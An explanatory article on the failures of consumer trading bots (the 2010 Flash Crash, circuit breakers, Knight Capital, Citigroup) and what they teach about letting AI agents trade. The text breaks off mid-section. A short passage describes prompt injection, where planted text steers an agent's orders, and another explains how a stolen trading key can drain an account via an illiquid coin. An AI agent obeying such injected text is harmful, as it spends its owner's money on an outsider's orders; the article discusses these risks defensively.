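# What failures of consumer algorithmic trading bots teach about delegating to agents

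## What a trading bot is given and how its losses arise

A trading bot is software that automatically places orders on its owner's account by fixed rules. People run bots at stockbrokers and on cryptocurrency exchanges, which stay open overnight and on weekends. Some owners write the software themselves. Others pay a service to send orders straight to their brokerage account, which the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the body that oversees US brokers, calls auto-trading in *Know the Risks of Auto-Trading Services Offered by Unregistered Entities* (2025). Either way, the owner hands over some money and the authority to spend it, then does something else while the bot trades. Consumers have delegated spending to trading bots for longer than to almost any other software, so the bots' failures provide an unusually long record of how such delegation can go wrong. That record matters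 more now that brokers also let AI agents trade for their customers.

### From signal to sale

A bot sends an order when it detects a signal, which is a condition set in its rules. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a help page from the US broker, gives a typical example: buy $100 of a certain stock every time its price drops 2% or more in a day. The order can be a market order, which takes whatever price is available, or a limit order, which sets the worst price the owner will accept.

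The order then goes to a broker, which chooses the market that will fill it. People who trade online don't have a direct connection to the market, though many think they do, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) explains in *Trade Execution* (2013). The price can change while the order is on its way. Crypto exchanges usually don't need a separate broker, because the exchange itself holds the customer's coins and matches the orders. Once the order fills, the owner has a position, which gains or loses value until another order closes it.

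A position can be long or short. According to the SEC's *Stock Purchases and Sales*, an investor with a long position owns the security and hopes it will rise, while an investor with a short position has generally sold a stock they don't own and hopes to buy it back for less. In the example from the SEC's *Investor Bulletin* on short sales, an investor borrows a share, sells it for $60 and later has to return one. The investor makes $20 if the price falls to $40 and loses $20 if it rises to $80. An investor with a long position can lose only what they paid, because a share can't fall below zero, but the loss on a short position has no limit because there is no limit to how high the price can rise.

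Leverage, which means controlling a position bigger than one's own stake, can also make a loss exceed the money in the account. The SEC's *Leveraged Investing Strategies* gives the example of an investor who buys a $50 share with $25 of their own and $25 borrowed from the broker. If the share rises to $75, the investor has doubled their money. If it drops to $15, the investor has lost the $25 and still owes the broker $10 plus interest. The broker can sell the customer's holdings before that happens, without asking, and chooses which ones to sell.

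Options create leverage through a contract instead of a loan. A US stock option gives its buyer the right to buy or sell 100 shares at a fixed price up to a set date. The buyer can lose only the price of the option, but the seller takes on an obligation that may cost far more. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) gives an example in which omitting one purchase multiplies the possible loss. A trader sells an option that lets its buyer sell the trader shares at $100, and for protection buys an option to sell shares at $95. The trader collects $1 a share on the pair and can lose at most $400. Without the protective purchase, the worst case is $9,900, about 25 times as much, though the trader is still betting that the price won't fall. People have also made this kind of mistake without software. Wang and Saxena describe a fund that had sold options on natural gas without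 protection. When the gas price jumped 18% in 2018, its roughly 290 clients learned that they had lost everything in their accounts and might still be in debt to the broker behind the trades.

Liquidity is the ease with which people can buy or sell something without moving its price. A quoted price covers only a certain number of shares, and a larger order has to take worse prices for the rest. Liquidity matters most when an owner finds a position they never wanted and has to unwind (close) it. The cost of unwinding includes the spread (the gap between the buying and selling prices) and any fall in price that the sale causes. This cost may be pennies for a small holding in a large company, but it can be a good part of the position's value for an obscure coin or a rarely traded option contract.

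### Three ways to hand over access

Most owners connect a bot to an exchange with an API key, a credential that lets a program act on an account without the owner's password. Each key has a permission scope, the list of actions it allows. The crypto exchange Kraken has separate permissions for reading balances, placing orders and withdrawing funds (*API key permissions*). It advises owners to grant only the permissions a key needs, and a key that only places orders doesn't need to withdraw. According to Binance's *Quick Start* for developers, a new key can only read until the owner changes the setting. Binance also refuses withdrawal permission to any key that the owner hasn't tied to particular internet addresses (Binance 2018, a help page last updated in 2025).

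The worst a trading bot can do depends on the API key it is given. A read-only key lets it expose the owner's finances, a trading key lets it run the account down through bad trades, and a withdrawal key lets it send everything away. A trading key is more dangerous than it looks, because a thief can use it to steal money without making a withdrawal from the victim's account. The thief buys a coin that hardly anyone trades, offers it for sale at ten times its price, and uses the stolen key to make the victim's account buy it.

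Kraken says that restricting an API key to specified IP addresses prevents almost all misuse, even if the key leaks. That sounds right when somebody copies the key and tries to use it from elsewhere, but the restriction doesn't stop an intruder who sends orders from the bot's own server.

A sub-account is a separate account that holds only the money a bot or agent may use. At Kraken each one has its own balance and keys, so a failing strategy can't draw on the funds of the others. Under Kraken's *Account Transfer* rules, moving money between the main account and a sub-account takes a key from the main account with withdrawal permission, which a bot has no reason to hold. Without that key, the most a bot can lose is whatever the owner put in, provided that the account can't borrow or sell short. Robinhood uses a similar arrangement for AI agents. The agent can trade only in its own dedicated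 account, but it can read the balances, positions and transaction history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts.

A private key is the secret that controls a blockchain wallet, and whoever holds it can move everything in the wallet. An ordinary wallet has no permission scopes, and no company can refuse or reverse a suspicious transfer. The owner cannot cancel a private key as they could an API key. If the key is stolen, they can only try to move the funds to a new wallet before the thief takes them. A bot with a private key can therefore lose everything in the wallet in one step, and the owner's main protection is to keep little in it.

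Some people instead give an auto-trading service their username and password, which place no limit on what the service can do in the account. FINRA warns against this.

A fixed-rule bot and an AI agent can use the same kinds of access. An AI agent is a language model that reads information, chooses steps and acts through tools such as a broker's order system. Ruppert, in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a January 2026 article for FINRA, describes AI agents as systems that plan and act "without predefined rules or logic programming". In practice many agents reach a broker through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that connects AI applications to outside tools and accounts. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* includes tools for simulating an order and getting warnings, placing the order, and cancelling it. Robinhood's sample instruction about buying after a 2% drop in a day shows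 how bots and agents differ. "A day" could mean since yesterday's close or any 24 hours. A bot's programmer has to choose one meaning before the bot can run, and can then test the rule on past prices. An agent chooses while trading, and may choose differently next week. It may also read the news before deciding, which gives whoever writes the news some influence over the order.

### A simple model of the loss

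A rough formula covers most of what can happen after something goes wrong:

**loss ≈ rate of loss × (time to detect + time to stop) + cost of unwinding**

The rate of loss is trades per minute times the average loss per trade. The time to detect is the period from the first bad trade until somebody notices, and the time to stop is the period from then until the last bad order. The total loss can't exceed the funds the software can access, unless leverage or short positions let the account go into debt.

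Suppose an owner puts $10,000 into a sub-account for a bot that trades a small cryptocurrency. After an update, a fault makes the bot buy and resell the coin 20 times a minute, losing $1 on each round trip. The owner is out and doesn't notice for 90 minutes. Logging in, finding the right page and cancelling the key takes another 10 minutes. By then the bot has lost $20 a minute for 100 minutes, or $2,000. The account also holds $6,000 worth of the coin, which the owner can sell only at 5% below the market price. Selling it adds $300, for a total loss of $2,300.

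Here is how the same accident turns out with one safeguard in place at a time. A pre-trade limit automatically blocks an order before it reaches the market if the order breaks a set limit on size, price or exposure. A kill switch stops the bot from sending further orders.

| Safeguard | What it reduces | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | | $2,300 |
| Limit of 5 round trips a minute | Rate of loss, from $20 to $5 a minute | $800 |
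| Alert once the account is down $200 | Time to detect, from 90 to 10 minutes | $700 |
| Kill switch on the owner's phone | Time to stop, from 10 minutes to 1 | $2,120 |
| Pre-trade limit of $1,000 held in any coin | Cost of unwinding, from $300 to $50 | $2,050 |
| Only $1,000 in the sub-account | Funds within reach | $1,000 at most |

The kill switch alone reduces the loss least, because the owner doesn't know for most of the 100 minutes that anything is wrong. Adding the alert brings the loss down to $520, more than half of which is the cost of unwinding. These numbers are invented, and a different accident would rank the safeguards differently, but official warnings about automated trading also emphasise the time terms. FINRA tells investors that they may lose a lot before they realise that any trades took place, and Robinhood cautions that AI-driven strategies may be hard to monitor or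 stop in real time. At $20 a minute, a bot would lose $10,000 in a little over eight hours, about the length of a night's sleep.

Two other common safeguards fit the formula less neatly. A stop-loss order, which is a standing instruction to sell once the price falls to a set level, shortens both time terms when a holding is losing value. It would not have helped here, because the bot could lose money without the coin's price falling. Human approval, which requires a person to confirm an action before the software carries it out, slows the rate of loss to the speed at which a person can read, but only if the person reads what they are approving.

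A limit built into a faulty program may fail along with it. For an AI agent, the limit has to run outside the model, in ordinary software that the model cannot skip or reinterpret.

The formula treats its terms as independent, but a bot that runs for longer often builds a bigger position that costs more to unwind. The formula also isn't much use for estimating losses to a thief with withdrawal permission, who needs almost no time to take everything the key gives access to. Debt also removes the cap on losses. If the bot in the $10,000 account had instead sold 100 shares short at $60, and the price had risen to $180 before anyone could close the position, the loss would be $12,000 and the owner would owe $2,000.

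### Four kinds of failure

Many people have lost money to trading bots that never existed. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Investment Fraud*, a joint alert from FINRA, the SEC and the state and provincial securities regulators, describes unregistered promoters who make claims such as "Our proprietary AI trading system can't lose!" This is ordinary fraud, and it differs from the failures of software that actually trades because limiting a bot's orders would not have helped the victims.

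Sometimes the owner's instructions are wrong and the software carries them out perfectly. For example, a rule that buys $100 of a stock after each 2% daily drop will put $3,000 into a falling stock if there are 30 such days during its decline. Losses like this tend to be slow and are hard to detect because nothing looks broken.

Faulty software does something its owner never asked for. The standard case is the brokerage firm Knight Capital, whose order system flooded the US stock market with unintended trades in 2012. Losses from such faults can grow so quickly that a delay of minutes matters.

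An outsider with stolen access can control the account, as happened to customers of the bot service 3Commas after their API keys leaked in 2022. An outsider can also take control through prompt injection, which is text placed where an AI agent will read it and worded so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Wang and Saxena point out that an attacker can steer an agent's orders this way without touching the model or the account. The owner still holds every credential, so cancelling keys and changing passwords won't restore control.

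Finally, a market can move against many bots at once. Each bot may be following sensible rules, but if they all sell on the same signal, every sale lowers the price that the others react to. AI agents could make this worse. According to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), many people base their agents on the same handful of public designs, which rely on the same language models and news sources, so a single shock can affect a large number of them at the same time. Closing a position costs more when everyone is trying to close theirs, and even an owner who notices at once and has a working kill switch may find no buyers near the last price. The main remedy at that scale is a circuit breaker, an exchange rule that pauses trading for everyone when prices move too far, and no individual owner can set one.

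## 2010 to 2016: the Flash Crash and automatic trading halts

US stock exchanges adopted most of their present circuit breakers because of the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The software behind the crash belonged to professional investors, but many who sold at the worst prices were ordinary customers with stop-loss orders.

### The crash, minute by minute

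The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, reconstructed the afternoon in a joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report's main passages and adds its own analysis of the trading records.

Bad news from Europe had already made investors nervous, and buyers were scarcer than usual. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, which are futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The sale, worth about $4.1 billion, was meant to protect the company against further falls in the price of shares it owned.

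The company left the selling to an algorithm, which was set to make up 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price or how long the job took. This was less cautious than it sounds, because the algorithm sold faster whenever volume rose, even if traders were just hurriedly passing the same contracts back and forth. According to the joint report, fast traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds shortly before the low, and ended up holding only about 200 more than before. All of that trading counted toward the volume that set the algorithm's pace. The company's first 75,000 contracts sold in about 20 minutes. On an earlier occasion, when it sold partly by hand and partly with algorithms that took account of price and time, the first 75,000 had taken more than five hours.

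High-frequency traders, firms whose software trades constantly and rarely holds anything for long, were among the first buyers. Other traders bought the futures and sold the matching shares or funds, which spread the selling to the stock market. Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 high-frequency accounts and found that together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts. Shortly before the low, these accounts sold about 2,000 of the contracts they had just bought, and prices fell further. The E-mini lost more than 5% in four and a half minutes.

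By 2:45:28 the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts. Fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders remained, less than 1% of the amount at the start of the day. At that moment the futures exchange's software stopped E-mini trading for five seconds, because the next trades would have fallen outside a preset price range. During the pause traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades could go through. The market then reopened with an auction, as it does each morning. Prices steadied, and by 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to where it had been before the drop.

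After the pause, the algorithm sold its remaining 40,000 contracts while prices were recovering. The pause had given buy orders a few seconds to build up instead of being filled one at a time as they arrived.

Shares and funds had no such pause. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 of them took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. Some sold for a penny because market makers at the time could meet their duty to quote a price by posting one they never expected anyone to accept. Many of the sellers were retail customers whose stop-loss orders had become instructions to sell at any price. The exchanges later cancelled the trades that were at least 60% off, but a customer who had sold at half price got nothing back. The stop-loss orders, meant as a safeguard, caused these customers' losses, since someone who held the same shares without such an order would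 have finished the half hour about where they started.

### The dispute over the cause

The joint report identified the sell programme as the trigger. CME Group (2010), which runs the futures exchange, objected that the programme was a legitimate hedge, made up only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume, and accounted for less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall. The programme sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising.

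The two sides mostly agree on the numbers but disagree about what to compare the selling with. CME Group used total volume, which counts a contract every time it changes hands. Kirilenko and colleagues used the number of contracts buyers were willing to keep. High-frequency traders and slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts that day or on the three days before. But in the minutes leading up to the crash, longer-term investors sold about 30,000 more contracts than other longer-term investors bought. Kirilenko and colleagues' comparison is better because somebody has to hold every contract sold, but it doesn't show that the programme would have crashed a calmer market.

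High-frequency traders took much of the public blame, but the study found that the relationship between their trading and price movements did not change when the market fell. They tended to buy as the price rose and sell as it fell, second by second, as they did on ordinary days. Their share of trading did shrink, from about 34% to 29%. These records show no software malfunction. The sell algorithm followed its instructions and the fast traders followed their usual strategies, but the combination was disastrous.

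In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his home near London, with manipulating the E-mini on the day of the crash by placing large orders he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty the following year. CME Group (2015) responded to the charges by repeating that the futures market had not caused the crash, and maintained that regulators had reached the same conclusion. That is hard to reconcile with the regulators' joint report, whose account of the crash begins with a sale of futures. Prosecutors alleged that Sarao had used similar tactics for years, but the market hadn't crashed on the other days, so his orders can't be the whole explanation.

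However much blame the sell programme deserves, its instructions had an obvious gap. The fund company let it sell faster as trading volume rose, even in a panic, and set no minimum price. A fixed maximum number of contracts per minute would have slowed the selling when volume surged, and a minimum price would have stopped it once the market fell below that price.

### How US halts work now

The SEC approved five-minute pauses for individual stocks as an experiment in June 2010. In May 2012 it approved revised market-wide circuit breakers and a system of price bands for individual securities, called Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD). Exchanges use both today. A separate SEC regulation, the market access rule, covers checks on a single broker's orders.

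| Halt | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide, level 1 | S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close | All US stock trading stops for 15 minutes |
| Market-wide, level 2 | S&P 500 falls 13% | Another 15 minutes |
| Market-wide, level 3 | S&P 500 falls 20% | Trading ends for the day |
| LULD, large companies and most exchange-traded funds | Price stuck for 15 seconds at a band 5% from its recent average | That security stops for at least 5 minutes |
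| LULD, most other stocks | The same, with a 10% band | The same |

The first two market-wide circuit breaker levels don't halt trading after 3:25 p.m. For most of the day, the LULD percentages apply to securities priced above $3, and cheaper ones have wider bands. The exchanges' own review, the *LULD 2025 Annual Report*, found no need to recalibrate the bands.

The market-wide breakers only respond to falls, while the LULD bands work in both directions. The exchanges set out the details in their *Plan to Address Extraordinary Market Volatility*. The starting point is a reference price, normally the average price of trades over the past five minutes. The LULD Plan gives the formula for the bands:

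**price band = reference price ± (reference price × percentage)**

Suppose a large company's stock has a reference price of $50. Its price bands are set 5% below and above that, at $47.50 and $52.50. After bad news, sellers lower their prices until the cheapest shares on offer cost $47.50. Exchanges won't allow trades below that, so a 15-second countdown begins. If buyers take every share offered at $47.50, or the sellers withdraw, trading continues and the exchanges calculate new bands. If some of those shares are still on offer after 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the stock pauses trading in it everywhere for at least five minutes.

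The stock reopens with an auction, where the bands don't apply. If the auction price is $46, that becomes the new reference price, so the bands move to $43.70 and $48.30, and the stock can fall another 5% before the next pause.

Suppose a customer holds 200 of these shares and has a stop-loss order at $47. They might expect to get about $9,400. But the stock's first trade below $47.50 is the auction at $46, which activates the order, and the shares then sell for whatever the next buyer will pay. At $46, that would be $9,200.

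The bands catch sudden moves but can miss slow ones, because the reference price follows the market. A stock that lost 1% every two minutes would be down about 26% after an hour without ever being 5% below its recent average. The designers intended this, because they wanted to stop sudden jumps while still letting prices adjust to real news. The bands therefore don't protect an owner whose bot keeps buying throughout a slow decline.

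Until now the bands have also covered only regular trading hours, from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m., and not the hours when owners are most likely to be asleep. In 2026 the SEC approved bands for overnight trading, and the exchanges expected the new trading hours and bands to begin on 6 December, according to the LULD Plan's *LULD Overnight Submission Letter*.

### August 2015: more than a thousand pauses

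The bands had their first severe test on Monday 24 August 2015. Fears about China's economy had set off heavy selling around the world, and within 15 minutes of US markets opening, more than a fifth of the companies in the S&P 500 fell at least 10% below Friday's close. The SEC's staff counted 1,278 trading pauses that day. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, 1,058 of them were in 327 exchange-traded products. Most of these products are exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a basket of assets and trade like a share.

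That averages more than three pauses per affected product. A single pause evidently didn't bring back enough buyers to keep most of them trading normally. But about 80% of exchange-traded products had no pauses.

In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, SEC economists Gerig and Murphy (2016) examined what set the paused funds apart. The quarter of ETFs whose trading volume had jumped most compared with earlier Mondays were seven times as likely to pause as the bottom quarter. The quarter that had lost the most standing orders to buy and sell were five times as likely to pause as the quarter that had lost the least. Much as in 2010, a rush of orders had arrived when there were few standing orders to trade against. Of the 231 funds in the sample that paused, 180 first did so in the opening 15 minutes, even though the bands in 2015 were twice as wide at that time of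 day.

Halts and delays in one place also made trading harder elsewhere. Traders normally keep an ETF's price close to the value of the shares it holds by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. That morning many shares listed on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) opened late, so nobody could be sure what the funds were worth. The late openings can't explain everything. InvestmentNews notes that a fund tracking the Nasdaq-100 index also swung wildly, even though all the Nasdaq's stocks had opened on time. Exchanges also made things worse by responding inconsistently. Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016) describes how they moved to align their procedures a year later.

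Meanwhile, the market-wide breaker never triggered. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reproduces part of the SEC staff's research note, explains why. The breaker depends on the official S&P 500 index, whose publisher took each company's price from the exchange that listed it. By 9:35 the NYSE had opened trading in only 38% of its S&P 500 companies. The index still used Friday's closing prices for the rest, so it showed a fall of at most 5.2%, while the largest fund tracking the same companies was down 7.8%. With up-to-date prices, the index would probably have fallen by more than 7%, triggering a 15-minute halt of the whole market.

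Any automatic safeguard can fail like this if it relies on old data. An alert meant to go off when an account is down $200 can go off an hour late if the balance it reads is an hour old. In 2026, an exchange's trading pause also failed to stop simulated crashes.

### China's four-day circuit breaker

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016. A 5% fall in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall would close the market for the day. The breaker triggered on its first day, 4 January. Trading resumed after 15 minutes, and the index reached the 7% limit within minutes. On 7 January the index hit both limits again, and the market closed for the day about half an hour after it had opened. The authorities suspended the breaker from the next day.

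The thresholds were too close together. Once trading resumed after the first halt, a further fall of two percentage points would end trading for the day, so anyone who might need to sell had good reason to sell immediately. In the US, the first and second levels are six points apart, and the second triggers only another 15-minute halt.

### Do halts speed up the fall?

China's experience looked like a clear case of the magnet effect, in which an approaching halt makes people sell sooner and so brings the halt closer. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models this precisely. In the model, investors who are optimistic about a stock borrow from pessimistic ones to buy more of it. This is fairly safe while the market is open, because the optimists can keep selling a little whenever the price drops. During a halt they can't sell, and a large fall could wipe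 them out, so they have to sell shares and pay off their loans before the halt begins. Only the pessimists are left to buy, and they will pay only a low price. Because everyone expects this, the price falls further and swings more as it nears the threshold than it would without a circuit breaker, which makes a halt more likely.

The argument is strongest for long halts. In the basic model, the market stays closed for the rest of the day, as it did in China after a 7% fall. An investor who can trade again in five minutes has much less reason to rush.

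Evidence from real markets is mixed. Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003) found that share prices in Taiwan sped up as they approached the daily limits, but mainly the upper limit, which panicked selling wouldn't explain. Abad and Pascual (2007), in *On the Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, found no magnet effect on the Spanish stock exchange, where reaching a limit led to a short auction. That design is much closer to Limit Up-Limit Down than Taiwan's is. The US market-wide breaker halted trading four times in March 2020, and a working group of exchanges and other firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market and done no harm. The exchanges were reviewing their own system, but a strong magnet effect might have been expected to pull the market down to the 13% level before the close of trading, and it never fell that far.

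The evidence from China is also inconclusive, because share prices were already falling for other reasons and nobody can observe how that week would have gone without the circuit breaker. The magnet effect probably matters when a halt will be long and the threshold is close, but there is little sign that it makes five-minute pauses counterproductive.

### What a halt does for one account

A five-minute halt gives a bot's owner enough time to cancel orders and disconnect the bot, if an alert reaches them and they know how to do it. The five-second pause of 2010 was useful only to other software and to traders already at their screens.

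A halt doesn't cap the loss. The stock in the example above lost 8% across a single pause, and nothing prevents more pauses from following. A halt also keeps the owner from selling. Someone who borrowed to buy the stock still owes the money, and someone who sold it short can't buy it back until trading resumes, when the price may be much higher.

A halt also doesn't respond to what is happening in any particular account. A faulty bot that loses $20 a minute by buying and reselling will empty a $10,000 account without moving the price enough to trigger a halt. When trading in one stock does pause, the bot can keep trading others, and unless its programmer planned for halts, it may treat the last price before the pause as the current one.

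Crypto traders have even less protection. Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) covers shares and funds listed on US stock exchanges, and crypto exchanges have no shared system like it. Some check individual orders before they trade. Binance rejects orders priced too far from the recent average, and Coinbase limits how far from the current price a market order can fill, but these checks don't pause trading. An exchange can also suspend trading on its own platform, but the coin's price will keep moving on the others. The closest equivalents to LULD are in related regulated markets. CME has price limits on its bitcoin futures, and US funds that hold bitcoin have LULD bands because they trade as shares. During a crash, trading in a bitcoin fund may therefore pause for five minutes while bitcoin keeps falling and bots keep trading it.

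## 2012 to 2022: erroneous orders at Knight Capital and Citigroup

Stopping one faulty program without halting the whole market requires checking that program's orders, preferably before they reach the exchange. The SEC's market access rule has required US brokers to run such checks since 2011. In 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million in one morning because none of its checks could stop its own order software. The fullest account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

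### The eighth server

Knight's order router received orders from elsewhere in the firm, called parent orders, and split each one into smaller child orders for the exchanges. If a customer wants 1,000 shares and no exchange has more than 100 at a good price, the router might send ten child orders for 100 shares each. It has to count the shares it has already bought so that it stops sending child orders once the parent order is filled.

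Knight's router lost count because of several small decisions made over nine years:

- In 2003 Knight stopped using a router function called Power Peg, but left the code on its servers, where an order could still activate it.
- In 2005 Knight moved the share counter to an earlier point in the router's code. This disconnected it from Power Peg, which could no longer tell when a parent order was complete. Nobody retested Power Peg after the move.
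- In July 2012 Knight wrote new code so that customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders, due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order, that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete the old function at the same time, so that "yes" would start the new one instead.
- From 27 July Knight installed the code in stages, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

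Each of these would have been harmless alone. Together they meant that an order carrying the flag would start the new function on seven servers, but on the eighth it would start Power Peg without its counter.

Knight had some warning before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. on 1 August. Starting at about 8:01, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 automatic emails that named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Power Peg was a function the firm had abandoned nine years earlier, so anyone who opened one of the emails might have wondered why it appeared in an error.

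When trading began, the seven updated servers handled their orders correctly. The eighth received 212 customer orders and kept sending child orders for each one after it had been filled. Another part of Knight's software recorded that the orders were complete but didn't pass this on to the router. In about 45 minutes Knight made over 4 million trades, an average of nearly 19,000 for each customer order. It was left with unwanted long positions worth about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and short positions worth about $3.15 billion in 74 others. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10%, so its own trades were moving prices against it.

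Knight did have a price check that kept each order within 9.5% of the best quote when the order arrived. It didn't apply to orders sent before the market opened for the morning auction, and all 212 were of that kind. The check might not have helped much anyway, because most of the damage came from the number of orders.

### Forty-five minutes without a stop

As the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw large positions building up in the firm's 33 Account, which held, among other things, trades that its systems couldn't match to a customer's order. But the screen they used to monitor the account wasn't connected to the router and sent no alerts. It also didn't show the account's limit, so staff had to know it already. Heavy trading made the figures late and inaccurate, and the account mixed trades from so many sources that staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from.

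Knight therefore spent almost all of the 45 minutes trying to stop the trades. According to the SEC, it had no procedure for such an emergency and no guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Its technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. To try to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly, so orders carrying the flag started Power Peg on those servers too.

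Undoing the update exposed seven servers to the faulty old version, because the update was the only thing protecting them. Undoing the latest change is still a sensible reaction when something breaks after an update, and it usually works. Disconnecting the router would have been safer than attempting any repair, but it would have interrupted customers whose orders were going through normally, which may be why nobody did it sooner. A written instruction to disconnect first and investigate afterwards would have spared the staff that decision.

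An automatic stop would have spared them more. The 33 Account had a gross position limit of $2 million, which means that its long and short positions together were not supposed to exceed that amount. Knight hadn't linked the limit to anything that could block an order. The gross position at the end was about $6.65 billion, built up in 2,700 seconds:

**$6.65 billion ÷ 2,700 seconds ≈ $2.5 million a second**

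At that rate the account would have passed its limit within about a second. The real pace must have varied, but even at a tenth of the average, the account would have passed the limit in about eight seconds. Knight eventually lost about 7% of the value of its unwanted positions, which on $2 million would be about $140,000.

Turning the $2 million guideline into an automatic stop might also have halted the router on ordinary days, because the account held other kinds of positions as well. But even a stop a hundred times higher, at $200 million, would have triggered in less than a minute and a half, with a loss to Knight of around $14 million.

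Knight already had this kind of safeguard elsewhere. For certain strategies of one trading group, its systems shut down trading automatically when losses passed a limit. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million the previous October, when one of its desks ran a weekend test and then mistakenly kept using the test data to quote prices on Monday morning. It changed the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but didn't consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders too. The SEC criticised Knight for preventing only a repeat of the same problem.

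### The market access rule

The market access rule (Rule 15c3-5) already applied to Knight when it sent the erroneous orders. The SEC adopted the rule in November 2010 in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*, and brokers had to comply from July 2011. It covers brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange or a similar trading system, including those that let customers use that connection.

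The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), which gives the views of the agency's staff, describes the checks a broker must make before sending an order. The broker's systems must reject orders that would take a customer, or the firm itself, past a preset credit or capital limit. They must also catch orders that are likely mistakes because their price or size is out of bounds, singly or over a short period, or because they look like duplicates. Other checks are legal, such as whether the customer is allowed to trade the security. The same requirements apply whether a person types in the order or a program generates it.

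The broker must keep the checks under its "direct and exclusive control". It can use software from an exchange or another supplier, but the supplier must be independent of the customer, and only the broker can change a customer's limit during the day. Otherwise, the person or program placing the orders could loosen their own limits.

Each year the broker must review whether its controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive certified only that the firm had "processes" to comply. The SEC counted this as a violation, though it accepted that the wording was an honest mistake.

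The review behind the certificate seems to have been the bigger problem. Knight's staff had listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that each one worked as intended, but they hadn't considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Even an accurate list of existing controls may not show that an important one is missing.

Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first enforcement action under Rule 15c3-5, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*. The settlement was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost in the accident. Knight had a strong financial incentive and a legal duty to prevent such a loss, yet no one had connected the $2 million limit to the router.

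The rule leaves the size of the limits to the broker's judgement. This is hard to avoid, because a sensible limit for a pension fund would be useless for a student. But it means a broker can technically comply with limits too high to stop anything.

### Untested changes at Everbright and Citigroup

Everbright Securities, a state-controlled Chinese broker, had a similar accident a year after Knight. On 16 August 2013 its software placed 26,082 unintended buy orders in two seconds, according to Shanghai Daily's *Stock surge blamed on flaws in the system*. The orders totalled 23.4 billion yuan (about $3.8 billion), of which 7.27 billion yuan traded, and Shanghai's main share index rose almost 6% within three minutes. The system that should have enforced the trading desk's daily limit of 80 million yuan failed. Chen (2013), in *Error costs Everbright millions*, reports that the firm had used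 the software for fewer than 15 trading days, had not tested it enough, and had never brought the department that ran it into its internal risk controls. The exchange's computers accepted the orders because each one was within the rules on its own, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange's *SSE Q&A on “Incident of Everbright Securities” on August 16*. The exchange let the trades stand, whereas US exchanges had cancelled some of Knight's, using a standard of 30% away from the opening price. Everbright sold funds and futures to limit its loss before it told the public about the error. The regulator treated this as insider trading, imposed penalties of 523 million yuan and banned four managers from the industry for life, according to Cai (2013), in *Regulator sets final penalties for trading error by Everbright*.

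Everbright and Knight each put a change into use without a test that would have exposed the fault, although Everbright's software was new and Knight's was old. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) describes how a change at Citigroup's London broker removed a safeguard. The authority is the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms.

In January 2021 Citigroup's staff asked for some checks in the firm's order router to be switched off because another system already performed them. Because of a bug, the change also disabled the check for duplicate child orders, and nobody noticed for four months. In May, a client's order for a single stock set off about 600 child orders a second. The exchange spotted the abnormal orders at 14:27. Citigroup stopped them at 14:45, after its software had generated 1,066,493 child orders. Citigroup's monitoring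 staff had seen nothing unusual because the alert would have come from the disabled check.

A second person comparing Knight's eight servers would probably have found the one that differed in minutes, and the SEC concluded that such a check could have averted the accident. The other two mistakes were harder to see. Moving Knight's share counter in 2005 caused no trouble for seven years, and Citigroup's bug affected a check that nobody had meant to change. Testers can find this kind of fault by sending a deliberately bad order through a test copy of the whole system to see whether anything blocks it. Citigroup tested its systems one at a time and did not follow an order from one to the next.

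### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

A year later the same London broker had a much more expensive accident, and this time the software did what a person had told it to. On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in the UK, a trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset the risk of a client's trade. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK markets, describes how the order passed through Citigroup's systems.

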